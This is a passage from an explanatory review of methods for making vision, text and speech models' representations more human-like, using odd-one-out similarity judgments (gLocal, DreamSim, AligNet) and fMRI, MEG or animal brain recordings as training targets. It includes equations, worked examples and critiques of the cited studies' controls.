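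The experiments support the prediction. Text encoders of the same size were trained in different ways, using 29,000 photographs with five captions each, and each encoder was compared with a separately trained image encoder. The overlap in nearest neighbours was 0.062 for the encoder trained on good pairs, 0.047 for the one trained on bad pairs and 0.042 for the one trained on next-token prediction, compared with 0.010 by chance. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph, one after the other, raised its score only to 0.043. This model had the same information as the encoder trained on good pairs, so the difference came from the objective. On a much larger collection of web text, training on good pairs reached about the same alignment as next-token prediction with 42 times fewer training samples.

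In the web collection, however, an AI system with access to the images had written two of the three texts for each one. When the researchers replaced those two texts with a paraphrase made from text alone, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The large-scale scores also come from the same 1,024 Wikipedia items that Koepke and colleagues found too sparse to test fine detail.

More important for our question, the target throughout was a vision network, not a person. "Slim" and "scrawny" can describe the same photograph but mean rather different things to a reader. An encoder that ignored this difference would align better with pictures but probably worse with people.

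One of their results, which applies whatever the target is, is that even a perfect solution to next-token prediction is unique only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it. In the toy example from the first section, one of the two networks triples the household coordinate. If its output layer divides the matching weights by three, both networks give every next word exactly the same probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the dog is nearer the wolf or nearer the sofa. Other features of training must determine which distances a model learns, and the broad agreement with human categories suggests that the results are often sensible. But because the loss doesn't fix these distances, at least in a model's last layer, a developer could in principle move some of them towards human ones without making the model any worse at predicting text.

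## How is a vision model trained on human similarity judgments?

Vision researchers have gone furthest in making a model's distances between things more like people's. As with a language model, they have room to change these distances, because an image classifier has to keep its categories apart but can arrange them in any way. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual training task doesn't directly reward a network for placing tabby cats nearer to other cats than to raccoons.

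Making a classifier more accurate doesn't reliably make its similarity judgments more like people's. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, classified better but didn't consistently agree more with people about the odd one out. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of pictures) all reduced the agreement between networks and people on how different two images look.

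### The odd-one-out loss

The main source of training data is THINGS, the collection behind the 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments mentioned earlier. The judgments use 1,854 pictures, one for each object, which can form about 1.06 billion triplets. People have judged less than 0.5% of these, so a model has to generalise to the rest.

Picking the odd one out amounts to choosing the other two as the closest pair. For a triplet $i, j, k$, a network gives three similarities, $S_{ij}$, $S_{ik}$ and $S_{jk}$, usually by multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results. To turn these into probabilities, we exponentiate each one, which makes it positive and keeps the order, and divide by the total so that the three add up to one. The probability of a pair $a, b$ is then

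$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

This is the softmax function, which language models also use to turn scores into next-token probabilities. If we treat the judgments as independent, the probability that the model gives to all the human answers is the product of its probabilities for each one. Making that product as large as possible is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm over the $n$ judgments:

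$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{odd}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log p(a_s, b_s)$$

where $a_s, b_s$ is the pair that the person left together. The loss has the same form as the next-token loss, with a pair of pictures in place of a word.

Suppose the three pairs have similarities 2, 1 and 0, and the person chose the first. The model gives that pair a probability of 0.67, so the loss is 0.41. If training raises its similarity to 3, the probability rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. The slope of the loss with respect to a pair's similarity is $p - 1$ for the chosen pair and $p$ for each of the others, where $p$ is that pair's probability. Training therefore initially pushes the chosen pair together (−0.33) and the other two apart (0.24 and 0.09). These slopes shrink as the chosen pair's probability approaches 1, but they never reach zero.

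### Why the loss needs a brake

The simplest way to use this loss is to freeze a trained network and learn a linear transformation of its embeddings, $x' = Wx + b$. The 2022 paper did this and found that the transformation also raised agreement with human judgments on objects outside its training data, and on two data sets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen. The transformation had therefore learned something fairly general about how people judge similarity.

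It can also do damage, which is easy to see with dog, wolf and sofa. In the second toy network from the first section, the household coordinate was three times too large, and the sofa ended up closer to the dog than the wolf was. Here is what the odd-one-out loss makes of three possible repairs, given that people pair the dog with the wolf:

| Household coordinate | Probability of dog–wolf | Loss |
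|---|---|---|
| Left at three times its size | 0.01 | 4.96 |
| Divided by three | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Deleted | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Dividing the household coordinate by three gives the right answer, but deleting it gives a lower loss, even though the dog and the wolf then have identical embeddings. Other triplets in the full data would depend on that coordinate, but the objects in each triplet were drawn at random, so hardly any triplet depends on the difference between two breeds of dog or two kinds of chair. A standard penalty on the size of $W$ makes the problem worse because it favors shrinking to zero any direction that isn't needed to predict the judgments.

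Muttenthaler and colleagues saw this in CLIP, a network that learns from pictures and their captions. After the "naive" transformation, which had only the standard penalty, just 12.2% of pictures had the same nearest neighbour as before. They therefore proposed a different objective, which they call gLocal because it changes global structure and preserves local structure:

$$\min_{W,b}\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{odd}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - cI\rVert_F^2$$

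The last term pulls $W$ towards $cI$, a transformation that only enlarges or shrinks the whole space evenly ($c$ is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries). A direction that the judgments don't mention is now best left alone. The local term looks at ImageNet pictures, for which there are no human judgments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} q_{ij}\log q'_{ij}$$

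Here $m$ is the number of pictures. $q_{ij}$ is a softmax over picture $i$'s similarities to all the others in the original space, so it is large when picture $j$ is close to picture $i$. $q'_{ij}$ is the same quantity after the transformation. The term grows when the transformation moves a picture away from its original neighbours. With this objective, 76.3% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour.

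The table gives results for one version of CLIP. In few-shot learning, the network stays frozen and a simple classifier learns new categories, here from five labelled pictures of each. For anomaly detection, the figure is the probability, in per cent, that an unusual picture gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one.

| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out agreement with people | 46.71 | 60.13 | 60.05 |
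| Few-shot accuracy | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

Human alignment is nearly the same in the last two columns, but few-shot accuracy differs by 22 percentage points, so checking alignment alone would have given no reason to avoid the naive version. The gLocal space was also closer to the naive space than to the original when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on the directions with the most variation. When Muttenthaler and colleagues removed the top ten of these directions, the gLocal space was closer to the original.

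The gains were largest for broad categories. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9% on a test with 13 broad classes, but only from 72.2% to 73.0% on one with 100 narrow classes. The new pictures in the broad test showed kinds of thing that the examples hadn't covered. Two other versions of CLIP became slightly worse at the narrow classes and at recognising textures. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels improved on the broad tests but hardly at all on the others.

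The researchers also trained the transformation on deliberately wrong answers, in which the odd one out was an item people had not picked. This either changed nothing or made few-shot learning and anomaly detection substantially worse, so the benefit depends on which answers the transformation is fitted to.

### Twenty thousand unanimous triplets

THINGS teaches broad categories because its triplets compare unrelated objects. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted to capture how similar people find pictures of the same kind of thing. They used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets, each from a single prompt, so that the pictures shared a subject but differed in pose, layout, colour or the number of items. People saw one picture as a reference and chose which of the other two was more like it. Over ten rounds, the researchers dropped every triplet on which people disagreed.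 They kept 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes and named the collection NIGHTS.

Their loss compares two distances from the reference, $d_{\text{near}}$ to the picture that people chose and $d_{\text{far}}$ to the other one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ 0.05 - (d_{\text{far}} - d_{\text{near}})\big)$$

Each distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If the two distances in a triplet are 0.32 and 0.30, the gap is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03, the amount by which the gap falls short of 0.05. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training, whereas under the odd-one-out loss it always would.

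Fu and colleagues changed the networks themselves instead of adding a transformation at the end. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them, about 0.67% of the parameters. This worked better than adjusting all the weights. The final model, which combines three networks, agreed with people on 96.16% of the test triplets. DINO, a network that learns from pictures alone, agreed with them on about 90% before tuning.

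A score this high is possible because the data contain only unanimous answers. The collection excludes four-fifths of the original triplets, so the training target leaves out much of what people see differently. That may suit a measure of visual similarity, but it makes the data a selective record of how people represent the world.

### Helping DINO, hurting DINOv2

Training a model to predict similarity judgments could make it worse at other tasks. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* by tuning several networks on NIGHTS and then using them for other tasks, including segmentation, which means labeling each point of a picture with the kind of thing it belongs to, and estimating how far away things are. For both of these tasks, they froze the tuned network and trained only a single linear layer.

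Results improved on 16 of 20 segmentation measures and 27 of 36 depth measures, but the two main networks fared very differently. DINO improved on all ten segmentation measures and all but one of its 18 depth measures. Its successor, DINOv2, improved on six and ten. A few of the scores:

| Test | DINO before | DINO after | DINOv2 before | DINOv2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ADE20k (higher is better) | 0.342 | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.418 |
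| Segmentation, Pascal VOC (higher is better) | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | 1.034 | 1.032 | 1.003 | 1.062 |
| Depth error, SUN-RGBD (lower is better) | 4.900 | 4.788 | 5.200 | 5.082 |

Sundaram and colleagues note that DINOv2's pretraining data already included these data sets, and that tuning on different pictures may have made the model fit them less well. This would explain the losses in the first three rows but not the result in the last row, where DINOv2 improved on every measure even though its pretraining data included those pictures too.

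The tuned networks were also better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same item, and choosing helpful examples to show a larger model, even for medical images. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that such networks also help identify what a person is looking at from brain recordings. Sundaram and colleagues found that training on the judgments in NIGHTS helped more than training on judgments about slight distortions or broad categories.

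### AligNet

For broad categories, a linear transformation can only rearrange what a network already represents. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried adjusting the whole network on the THINGS judgments, using many settings. In almost every case, the network became worse than before at learning a category from one example. It overfitted, as expected when a network with tens of millions of parameters learns from 1,854 pictures.

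AligNet uses the human data to train a teacher model, which then labels far more pictures. Google DeepMind (2025), where much of the work took place, announced the paper's publication in *Nature* in November 2025.

The teacher is a large network called SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from pictures and captions. The researchers froze it and fitted a transformation $Wx + b$ to the 4.7 million judgments, again keeping $W$ close to a uniform rescaling. Agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. They left out the local term from 2023, and performance on other tasks fell no further without it. The transformation apparently doesn't need that term, though it does need some constraint to keep it close to the original space.

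They then ran 1.28 million ImageNet pictures through the teacher, sorted the results into clusters, and drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet the teacher gives three probabilities, $t$, one for each pair. A student network gives its own, $s$, and learns to match them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AligNet}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} t\,\log\frac{t}{s} \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

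The second term keeps the student's parameters $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$, for the same reason as before.

Matching probabilities instead of single choices lets the student learn how confident to be. If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for a triplet, a student that gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 picks the same odd one out. The odd-one-out loss would be only 0.02, but the first term here is 0.71 because the student is far too confident. The teacher learned from a statistical model's estimates of how people would divide over each triplet, which were derived from the human judgments.

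This seems to have worked. On triplets of images from broadly different categories, the original networks' uncertainty was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. After AligNet, the correlations were about 0.5.

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people to test how well networks agree with people at different levels of category. Some triplets had three pictures from different categories (broad), some had three from the same category (fine), and some had two from one category and one from another. Most networks were already good at the last kind before AligNet. After AligNet, the student networks agreed with people on about 93% to 94% of these triplets, but one had already reached 93.7% before it.

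The other two kinds left more room for improvement. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which each network agreed with most people. The control column is for students trained the same way, but with a teacher that had not been trained on the human judgments.

| Network and triplets | Original | Control | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, broad | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| Trained on labels, fine | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
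| SigLIP (smaller version), broad | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| SigLIP (smaller version), fine | 53.4 | 57.4 | 60.9 |
| DINOv2, broad | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2, fine | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |

A single person agreed with the majority of the others on only 61.9% of the broad triplets. AligNet's student models do better because they predict the typical answer, while any one person sometimes judges differently from most people.

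The improvement on fine triplets is odd, because the THINGS judgments contain almost no information about differences within a category. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that it comes from combining human information about broad categories with the finer detail already represented in the teacher model. On another data set, AligNet had a clear advantage over the control for animals and cars but apparently none for fruit, furniture or vegetables, perhaps because THINGS has more animals and vehicles.

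### Which gains need the human judgments?

AligNet gives a student both a human-like similarity structure and ten million training examples from a strong network, so the control is needed to separate their effects. In the table, the control, which leaves out the human judgments, accounts for 20 of the 32 percentage points that the network trained on labels gained on broad triplets. For DINOv2, however, the same control training reduced agreement with people, so the whole improvement depends on the human judgments.

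Human judgments contribute much less on practical tasks. With one labelled picture per category, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set, and raised DINOv2's score on a set of pet photographs to 2.7 times its original value. But most of the average gain also appeared in the control. In a larger comparison, the version with human judgments beat the control in 80 of 110 combinations, which Muttenthaler and colleagues call a small but significant advantage.

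Robustness also improved. Accuracy on a set of photographs that tend to fool networks rose by 5.6 percentage points on average, and by up to 9.5. Across several variants of ImageNet, it rose by an average of 2.6 points. Results were mixed for blurred or noisy pictures and for drawings and sculptures, on which the SigLIP models became slightly worse. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, gained almost nothing on these tests and sometimes did worse.

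AligNet also helped every network when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures, such as poodles after training on dalmatians. The evidence that the human data caused this improvement is indirect. Some students outperformed their teacher, and the teacher improved when it trained on its own labels. The researchers take this as a sign that the human data matters more for this task. The choice of triplets could also explain much of the improvement, because drawing two pictures from one cluster and one from another already teaches broad categories. Random triplets gave much worse results in the one-example test.

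The judgments most clearly change which pictures the network treats as similar. Within each ImageNet category, the researchers looked for pairs of pictures on which an AligNet student and its control disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar 200 such pairs were in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet student's similarities and at −0.12 with the control's. The control seemed to separate pictures by superficial features such as colour or style.

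Vision models still need ordinary pretraining. A network trained only on AligNet, starting from random values, did nearly as well as the others at matching human judgments and recognising unfamiliar subtypes. But given one example per category, it classified only about 27% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP network of the same size.

### Can low alignment help too?

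In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue that the relation between human alignment and few-shot learning is U-shaped, with the worst results in the middle. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the sofa?" The student interprets each answer in its own representation space. If the two spaces disagree on a proportion ε of such questions, each answer has a chance ε of misleading the student, like a bit that flips on a noisy telephone line. Information theory gives the amount of useful information per answer:

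$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

The number of answers the student needs is proportional to $1/C$:

| Agreement with the teacher | Information per answer (bits) | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student that disagrees 90% of the time learns as quickly as one that agrees 90% of the time, because it can work out that the answers are usually wrong and reverse them. A student that disagrees half the time can't do this, because it can't tell which answers to reverse.

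Sucholutsky and Griffiths then compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments and found that the networks most and least aligned with people tended to do better than those in between. On photographs that tend to fool networks, the five most aligned networks averaged 59.9% accuracy, the five nearest average alignment 10.3%, and the five least aligned 30.9%. A network's distance from average alignment, in either direction, predicted about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from one example. The effect was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look very different from the pictures people had judged.

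The theory and the data don't fit together as well as this suggests. In the theory, learning is worst at 50% agreement, and a network below that learns well only if it *systematically* disagrees with people. In the data, "medium" means close to the average of the 491 networks, whatever that average is. Few networks are likely to disagree with people systematically. The least aligned ones in the AligNet study had correlations of about 0.04 with human similarities, which is roughly where the theory predicts the worst learning. A simpler explanation for the left side of the U is that some kinds of network learn well for reasons unrelated to human similarity. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy throughout.

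A small increase in alignment could still make a network worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that developers who can't reach high alignment might do better to avoid it. But they compared different networks and didn't train any to be more aligned. AligNet raised a network's alignment from a correlation of 0.04 to 0.75 and improved it on most tasks, so a developer can at least get past the range where more alignment hurts, if there is one.

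### Training on where people look

The experiment with the telltale patch showed that matching similarities doesn't determine which parts of a picture a network uses. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) chose a target that addresses this directly. They compared 84 networks with people and found that the more accurate networks matched people less closely in which parts of the picture they relied on, or in how they used them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a review of this work, reports that this trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people holds across three data sets.

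Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\delta\big(g(x), \phi(x)\big)$$

In this simplified form, $\phi(x)$ is a map of the parts of picture $x$ that people find important for recognising the object, and $g(x)$ is a map of the parts that most affect the network's answer. The human maps come from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the informative parts of a picture. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) describes training six networks this way on ImageNet, using only the classification loss for pictures without a human map. Fel and colleagues report that the harmonizer made networks both more human-like and more accurate, so the trade-off they had found isn't inevitable.

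The two targets may have different benefits. Two papers test whether human alignment makes a network's internal features easier to understand. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, measured this by showing people what a feature responds to and asking them to predict where it will respond in a new picture. Features from networks trained on labels were easier to predict than those from networks trained without labels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that interpretability correlated strongly with agreement with people's broad similarity judgments, but not significantly with whether a network used the same parts of a picture as people (ρ = 0.14 on one measure). The p-values imply that the comparison of picture parts covered only six networks, which is too few to rule out a substantial relationship.

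## Can brain recordings serve as a training target?

Similarity judgments cover only what researchers thought to ask about. Brain recordings don't have this limit, because a scanner takes tens of thousands of measurements every two seconds while a person listens to a story, without asking them any questions. If those measurements reflect how people represent the story, a network might be able to learn from them.

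Researchers record brain activity while people or animals take in pictures, speech or text, and then feed the same material to a network. They add a loss that rewards the network for matching the recording, usually by predicting it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \lVert r_t - H\bar{v}_t\rVert^2$$

Here $r_t$ is the recording at time $t$, $\bar{v}_t$ summarises the network's embeddings of the material leading up to $t$, and $H$ is a layer of weights that turns embeddings into predicted brain activity. An encoding model fits only $H$, while brain-tuning also adjusts the network's parameters.

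Training can instead match similarities, so that the network represents two pictures similarly if the brain responds to them similarly. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* that this constrains the network more tightly than the prediction loss does, because $H$ can compensate for many changes to the network's space, such as the stretched household coordinate in the first section. Most work on speech and text uses the prediction loss, so a brain-tuned language model may predict brain responses much better without its distances becoming any more human-like.

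### Slow blood and noisy neurons

No recording method gives a full picture of a working brain.

| Method | What it picks up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Blood oxygen at tens of thousands of locations | Slow, with an image about every two seconds |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp, in milliseconds | Imprecise about location |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head, in milliseconds | Imprecise about location |
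| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity close to each electrode, in milliseconds | Needs surgery and covers few places |
| Two-photon microscopy | Thousands of individual neurons | Mostly limited to animals |

The blood response that fMRI measures peaks five to eight seconds after neurons become active. If a new word appears on a screen every half second, the reader sees another 10 to 16 words before the response to the first one peaks. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) therefore gave their network the 20 words shown in the ten seconds before each scan. Studies of speech use a similar window of audio.

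To deal with noise, researchers present some items repeatedly and see how much the response varies. In their study of mice, Li and colleagues weighted each neuron by the spread of its average responses to different pictures divided by the spread of its responses to the same picture. A neuron with spreads of 1 and 4, for example, gets a weight of 0.25. With fMRI, researchers can use repeated stories to estimate a noise ceiling for each location and drop those where it is low. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, kept only locations with a ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person.

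### What mice can teach an image classifier

Random noise that barely affects people can ruin an image classifier's accuracy. An adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's output, can succeed with a change that people don't notice. Li and colleagues wanted to see whether a more brain-like representation would make classifiers harder to fool.

Researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs, for half a second each, while the animals ran on a treadmill. A two-photon microscope recorded about 8,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The mice saw 100 of the pictures ten times and the rest only once. Similarities computed from single viewings were noisy, correlating at only 0.39 with the averages over repeats. They therefore trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses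 from the picture, the animal's pupils and its running speed, and computed similarities from these predictions, which raised the correlation to 0.73.

The classifier then learned two things at once, to label small photographs and to match the mouse similarities for millions of pairs of pictures. For a pair $i, j$, the alignment loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big(\operatorname{arctanh} S_{ij}^{\text{network}} - \operatorname{arctanh} S_{ij}^{\text{mouse}}\big)^2$$

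The arctanh function stretches the ends of the similarity scale. A model similarity of 0.9 adds 0.14 to the loss when the mouse similarity is 0.8, while a model similarity of 0.1 adds only 0.01 when the mouse similarity is 0. The loss therefore penalizes errors most for pictures that the mouse brain represents as nearly the same.

At the highest level of random noise, the classifier got about 50% of pictures right, compared with about 20% for one trained only on labels. It lost a little accuracy on clean pictures. For adversarial attacks, the table gives the median size of the smallest change that fooled each network, measured both by the largest change to any pixel and by the overall change to the picture. Higher values mean the network was harder to fool.

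| Target for the similarities | Largest pixel change | Overall change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| A layer of another image classifier | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled target contains the same numbers as the real one but assigns them to the wrong pairs, so it contains no information about how a mouse sees. It still produced about half of the improvement. This raises the main objection to brain-based losses, which is that they may help by regularisation, meaning that almost any extra constraint can stop a network from relying on accidents of its training data. The other half seems to depend on the correct pairing. But the raw recordings, without the predictive network to clean them up, didn't give the same increase in robustness to random noise.

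The correct pairing needn't come from a brain, though. Primary visual cortex responds mainly to simple features such as oriented bars, so its similarities may be close to the similarities between the pictures themselves. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) found a correlation of 0.83 between the mouse-based similarities and similarities computed directly from the pixels. It keeps Li's loss but replaces the mouse target with a version of the pixel similarities, which require no brain recordings.

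Activity in a later visual area should be harder to imitate with pixels. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022) used electrode recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques, an area that earlier sections described as important for recognising objects. The team adjusted whole networks to match these recordings while preserving their accuracy at naming objects. Across many training settings, networks that better matched recordings from animals left out of training also made mistakes more like people's on individual pictures and resisted adversarial attacks better. At least some of the training used a loss based on CKA, which gives little weight to fine distinctions. But the loss didn't directly reward human-like mistakes, so the comparison with people is a separate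 check.

The improvements carried over to pictures with a different visual style, but not to kinds of object missing from the monkeys' training pictures. If the networks had learned a general way of seeing from the monkeys, we would expect some benefit for new objects. Dapello and colleagues called for larger neural data sets.

Later work on vision has been less encouraging. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024), which used human EEG, states its result in its title. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks, remains a much stronger defence against those kinds of attack. Li and colleagues cite a score of 0.029 for it on the first measure in the table, over eight times their own, though they say it does worse against other kinds of attack. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as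 robust* (2022) questions whether monkey neurons are more robust than networks trained this way.

Robustness doesn't seem to require brain-like representations either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine adversarially trained networks and found them no closer to macaque visual cortex than ordinary ones. So robustness is weak evidence that a network matches a brain, even if such a match does make networks more robust.

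### Six hours of stories

In an early study using text, Schwartz and colleagues tuned BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, to predict brain recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Nine people had read the chapter in an fMRI scanner, one word at a time, and eight had read it during MEG recording. The chapter has 5,176 words, which take about 43 minutes to read at that pace. After tuning, BERT was better at predicting brain activity in most areas associated with language.

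The researchers also ran two tuned versions on GLUE, a set of standard language tests. Most scores hardly changed. The largest rise was from 61.0 to 65.4, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and scores for judging how similar two sentences are in meaning fell slightly. The researchers took the original BERT's scores from a software company's published figures and had no version tuned on shuffled recordings, so small differences mean little. They concluded only that tuning did no harm.

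Moussa and colleagues had much more data per person. Eight people had each listened to 27 autobiographical stories from the *Moth Radio Hour* podcast, 6.4 hours in all. The researchers tuned three speech models of about 90 million parameters each, which were Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound. They made a separate version of each model for each listener and held back one story for testing.

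Brain-tuning might fix a weakness in speech models. Much of their success at predicting brain activity, even in areas that process meaning, comes from the sound of the words. To measure this, the researchers removed the part of a model's representation they could predict from a sound feature, such as which speech sounds occur together, and checked how far the model's score for predicting brain activity fell. If it fell from 0.30 to 0.12, for instance, 60% of the score would depend on that feature.

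After tuning, this dependence fell in language areas for all three models. Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT also predicted activity in these areas about 30% better, while Whisper's predictions did not improve significantly. Predictions for the primary auditory cortex, which handles sound at an earlier stage, did not improve significantly for any model.

The tuned models also did better on five of six speech tasks:

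- turning speech into text
- identifying which speech sounds occur in a clip
- recognising single spoken words
- working out what action a spoken command asks for
- telling apart three types of sentence in a collection of recorded speech

The exception was recognising the speaker's emotion, which improved slightly for one model and got slightly worse for the other two. Moussa and colleagues show the size of these improvements in charts but do not give exact figures. They describe the largest as gains in semantic understanding, the grasp of what words mean.

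I'm not convinced that the label "semantic" fits. Two of the tasks that benefited most were identifying speech sounds and telling apart sentence types, which differ in the sounds they were designed to cover. The researchers classed these tasks as semantic partly because training a speech model to imitate a text model also improves them. But a text model's representation reveals which words occur, and knowing the words helps predict the sounds. The distances between words are better evidence. Tuning weakened the later layers' tendency to place words that sound alike ("divine" and "divide") closer together than words with related meanings ("divine" and "god").

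### What else could produce the gain?

The speech study has some of the most informative controls in this literature. In each, the researchers trained on the same stories but changed what the network had to predict.

| What the network learned to predict | Performance on the speech tasks |
|---|---|
| The matching brain scans | Better than the original on nearly all |
| Scans from other moments in the stories | Generally worse than the original |
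| Hidden parts of the audio, as in pretraining | About the same as the original |
| Internal activity of a larger speech model | Same or better, but usually below brain-tuning |
| Internal activity of Llama 2, a text model | Better on two tasks, and slightly above brain-tuning on those |

The second row is fairly strong evidence that simple regularisation doesn't explain the improvement, because mismatched scans have the same noise and general character as matching ones but made the models worse. The third row shows that a few extra hours of audio weren't responsible either. So the brain recordings contained something useful about what the person was hearing.

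The last row suggests that a model trained on text can also provide it. Llama 2 was at least as good a teacher on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most. Unlike brain recordings, it has no blood-flow delay, and researchers can run it on as much speech as they like. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), a larger brain-tuning experiment eventually matched Llama 2 on the same two tasks but didn't beat it.

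Brain-tuning outperformed the text-model teacher at predicting brain activity, and its predictions kept improving as the researchers added recordings. Brain recordings therefore seem to contain some information that Llama 2 doesn't provide. It is much less clear whether that information is useful for anything besides predicting brain activity.

### Making a text model less brain-like

If brain-like representations matter for language, removing them from a model should make it worse at language. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, using BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, along with fMRI recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* or *Moth* stories.

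Researchers added a layer to a language model and trained that layer to predict brain scans, but reversed the training signal as it passed from the layer into the rest of the network. The network therefore learned to make the layer's predictions worse, while the ordinary language loss kept the network good at predicting words. They trained a control network the same way, but with the scans in scrambled order, so there was little real brain information to remove.

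The two kinds of network predicted words about equally well, but the control did better more often across more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other language skills. For GPT-2, however, the difference narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the *Moth* stories, where the researchers had removed less of the brain information.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. I think the experiment supports a weaker claim. A reader's brain activity depends on the text, so a network that can no longer predict that activity has probably lost information about the text. That loss would lower its scores on language tests whether or not the brain's way of organising that information is special. A useful further control would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that is only weakly related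 to brain activity.

They also tuned models *towards* the recordings, and these models beat the scrambled control in every setting, especially on grammar and meaning. The comparison is imperfect because the control was trained with the reversed signal and the brain-tuned models were not. Scrambled scans without the reversal would have been a better control.

The brain-tuned models did better than the original models in most settings but worse in some. This is the comparison that matters to a developer, who can always choose not to tune a model. Merlin and Toneva counted a win whenever a difference was statistically significant, however small, so the win rates don't measure how much better or worse the models became.

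### New people and bigger models

A model tuned on one person's brain recordings may learn more than the quirks of that person or the scanner. Schwartz and colleagues tuned BERT on the participant whose activity was easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted only the final layer of weights for each of the other participants. The frozen model predicted those participants' activity better than the original BERT did.

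In a more thorough test, Moussa and Toneva tuned speech models on brain recordings from three people who each listened to about 16 hours of stories. They first mapped the recordings onto a common brain surface. Training on each person's response in turn worked better than training on the average of the three, perhaps because averaging discards useful information about individuals. The tuned models needed only about a fifth as much data as the originals to predict brain activity equally well in five people not used in the tuning. With all the data, the tuned models' alignment with brain activity was up to 50% higher than the originals'.

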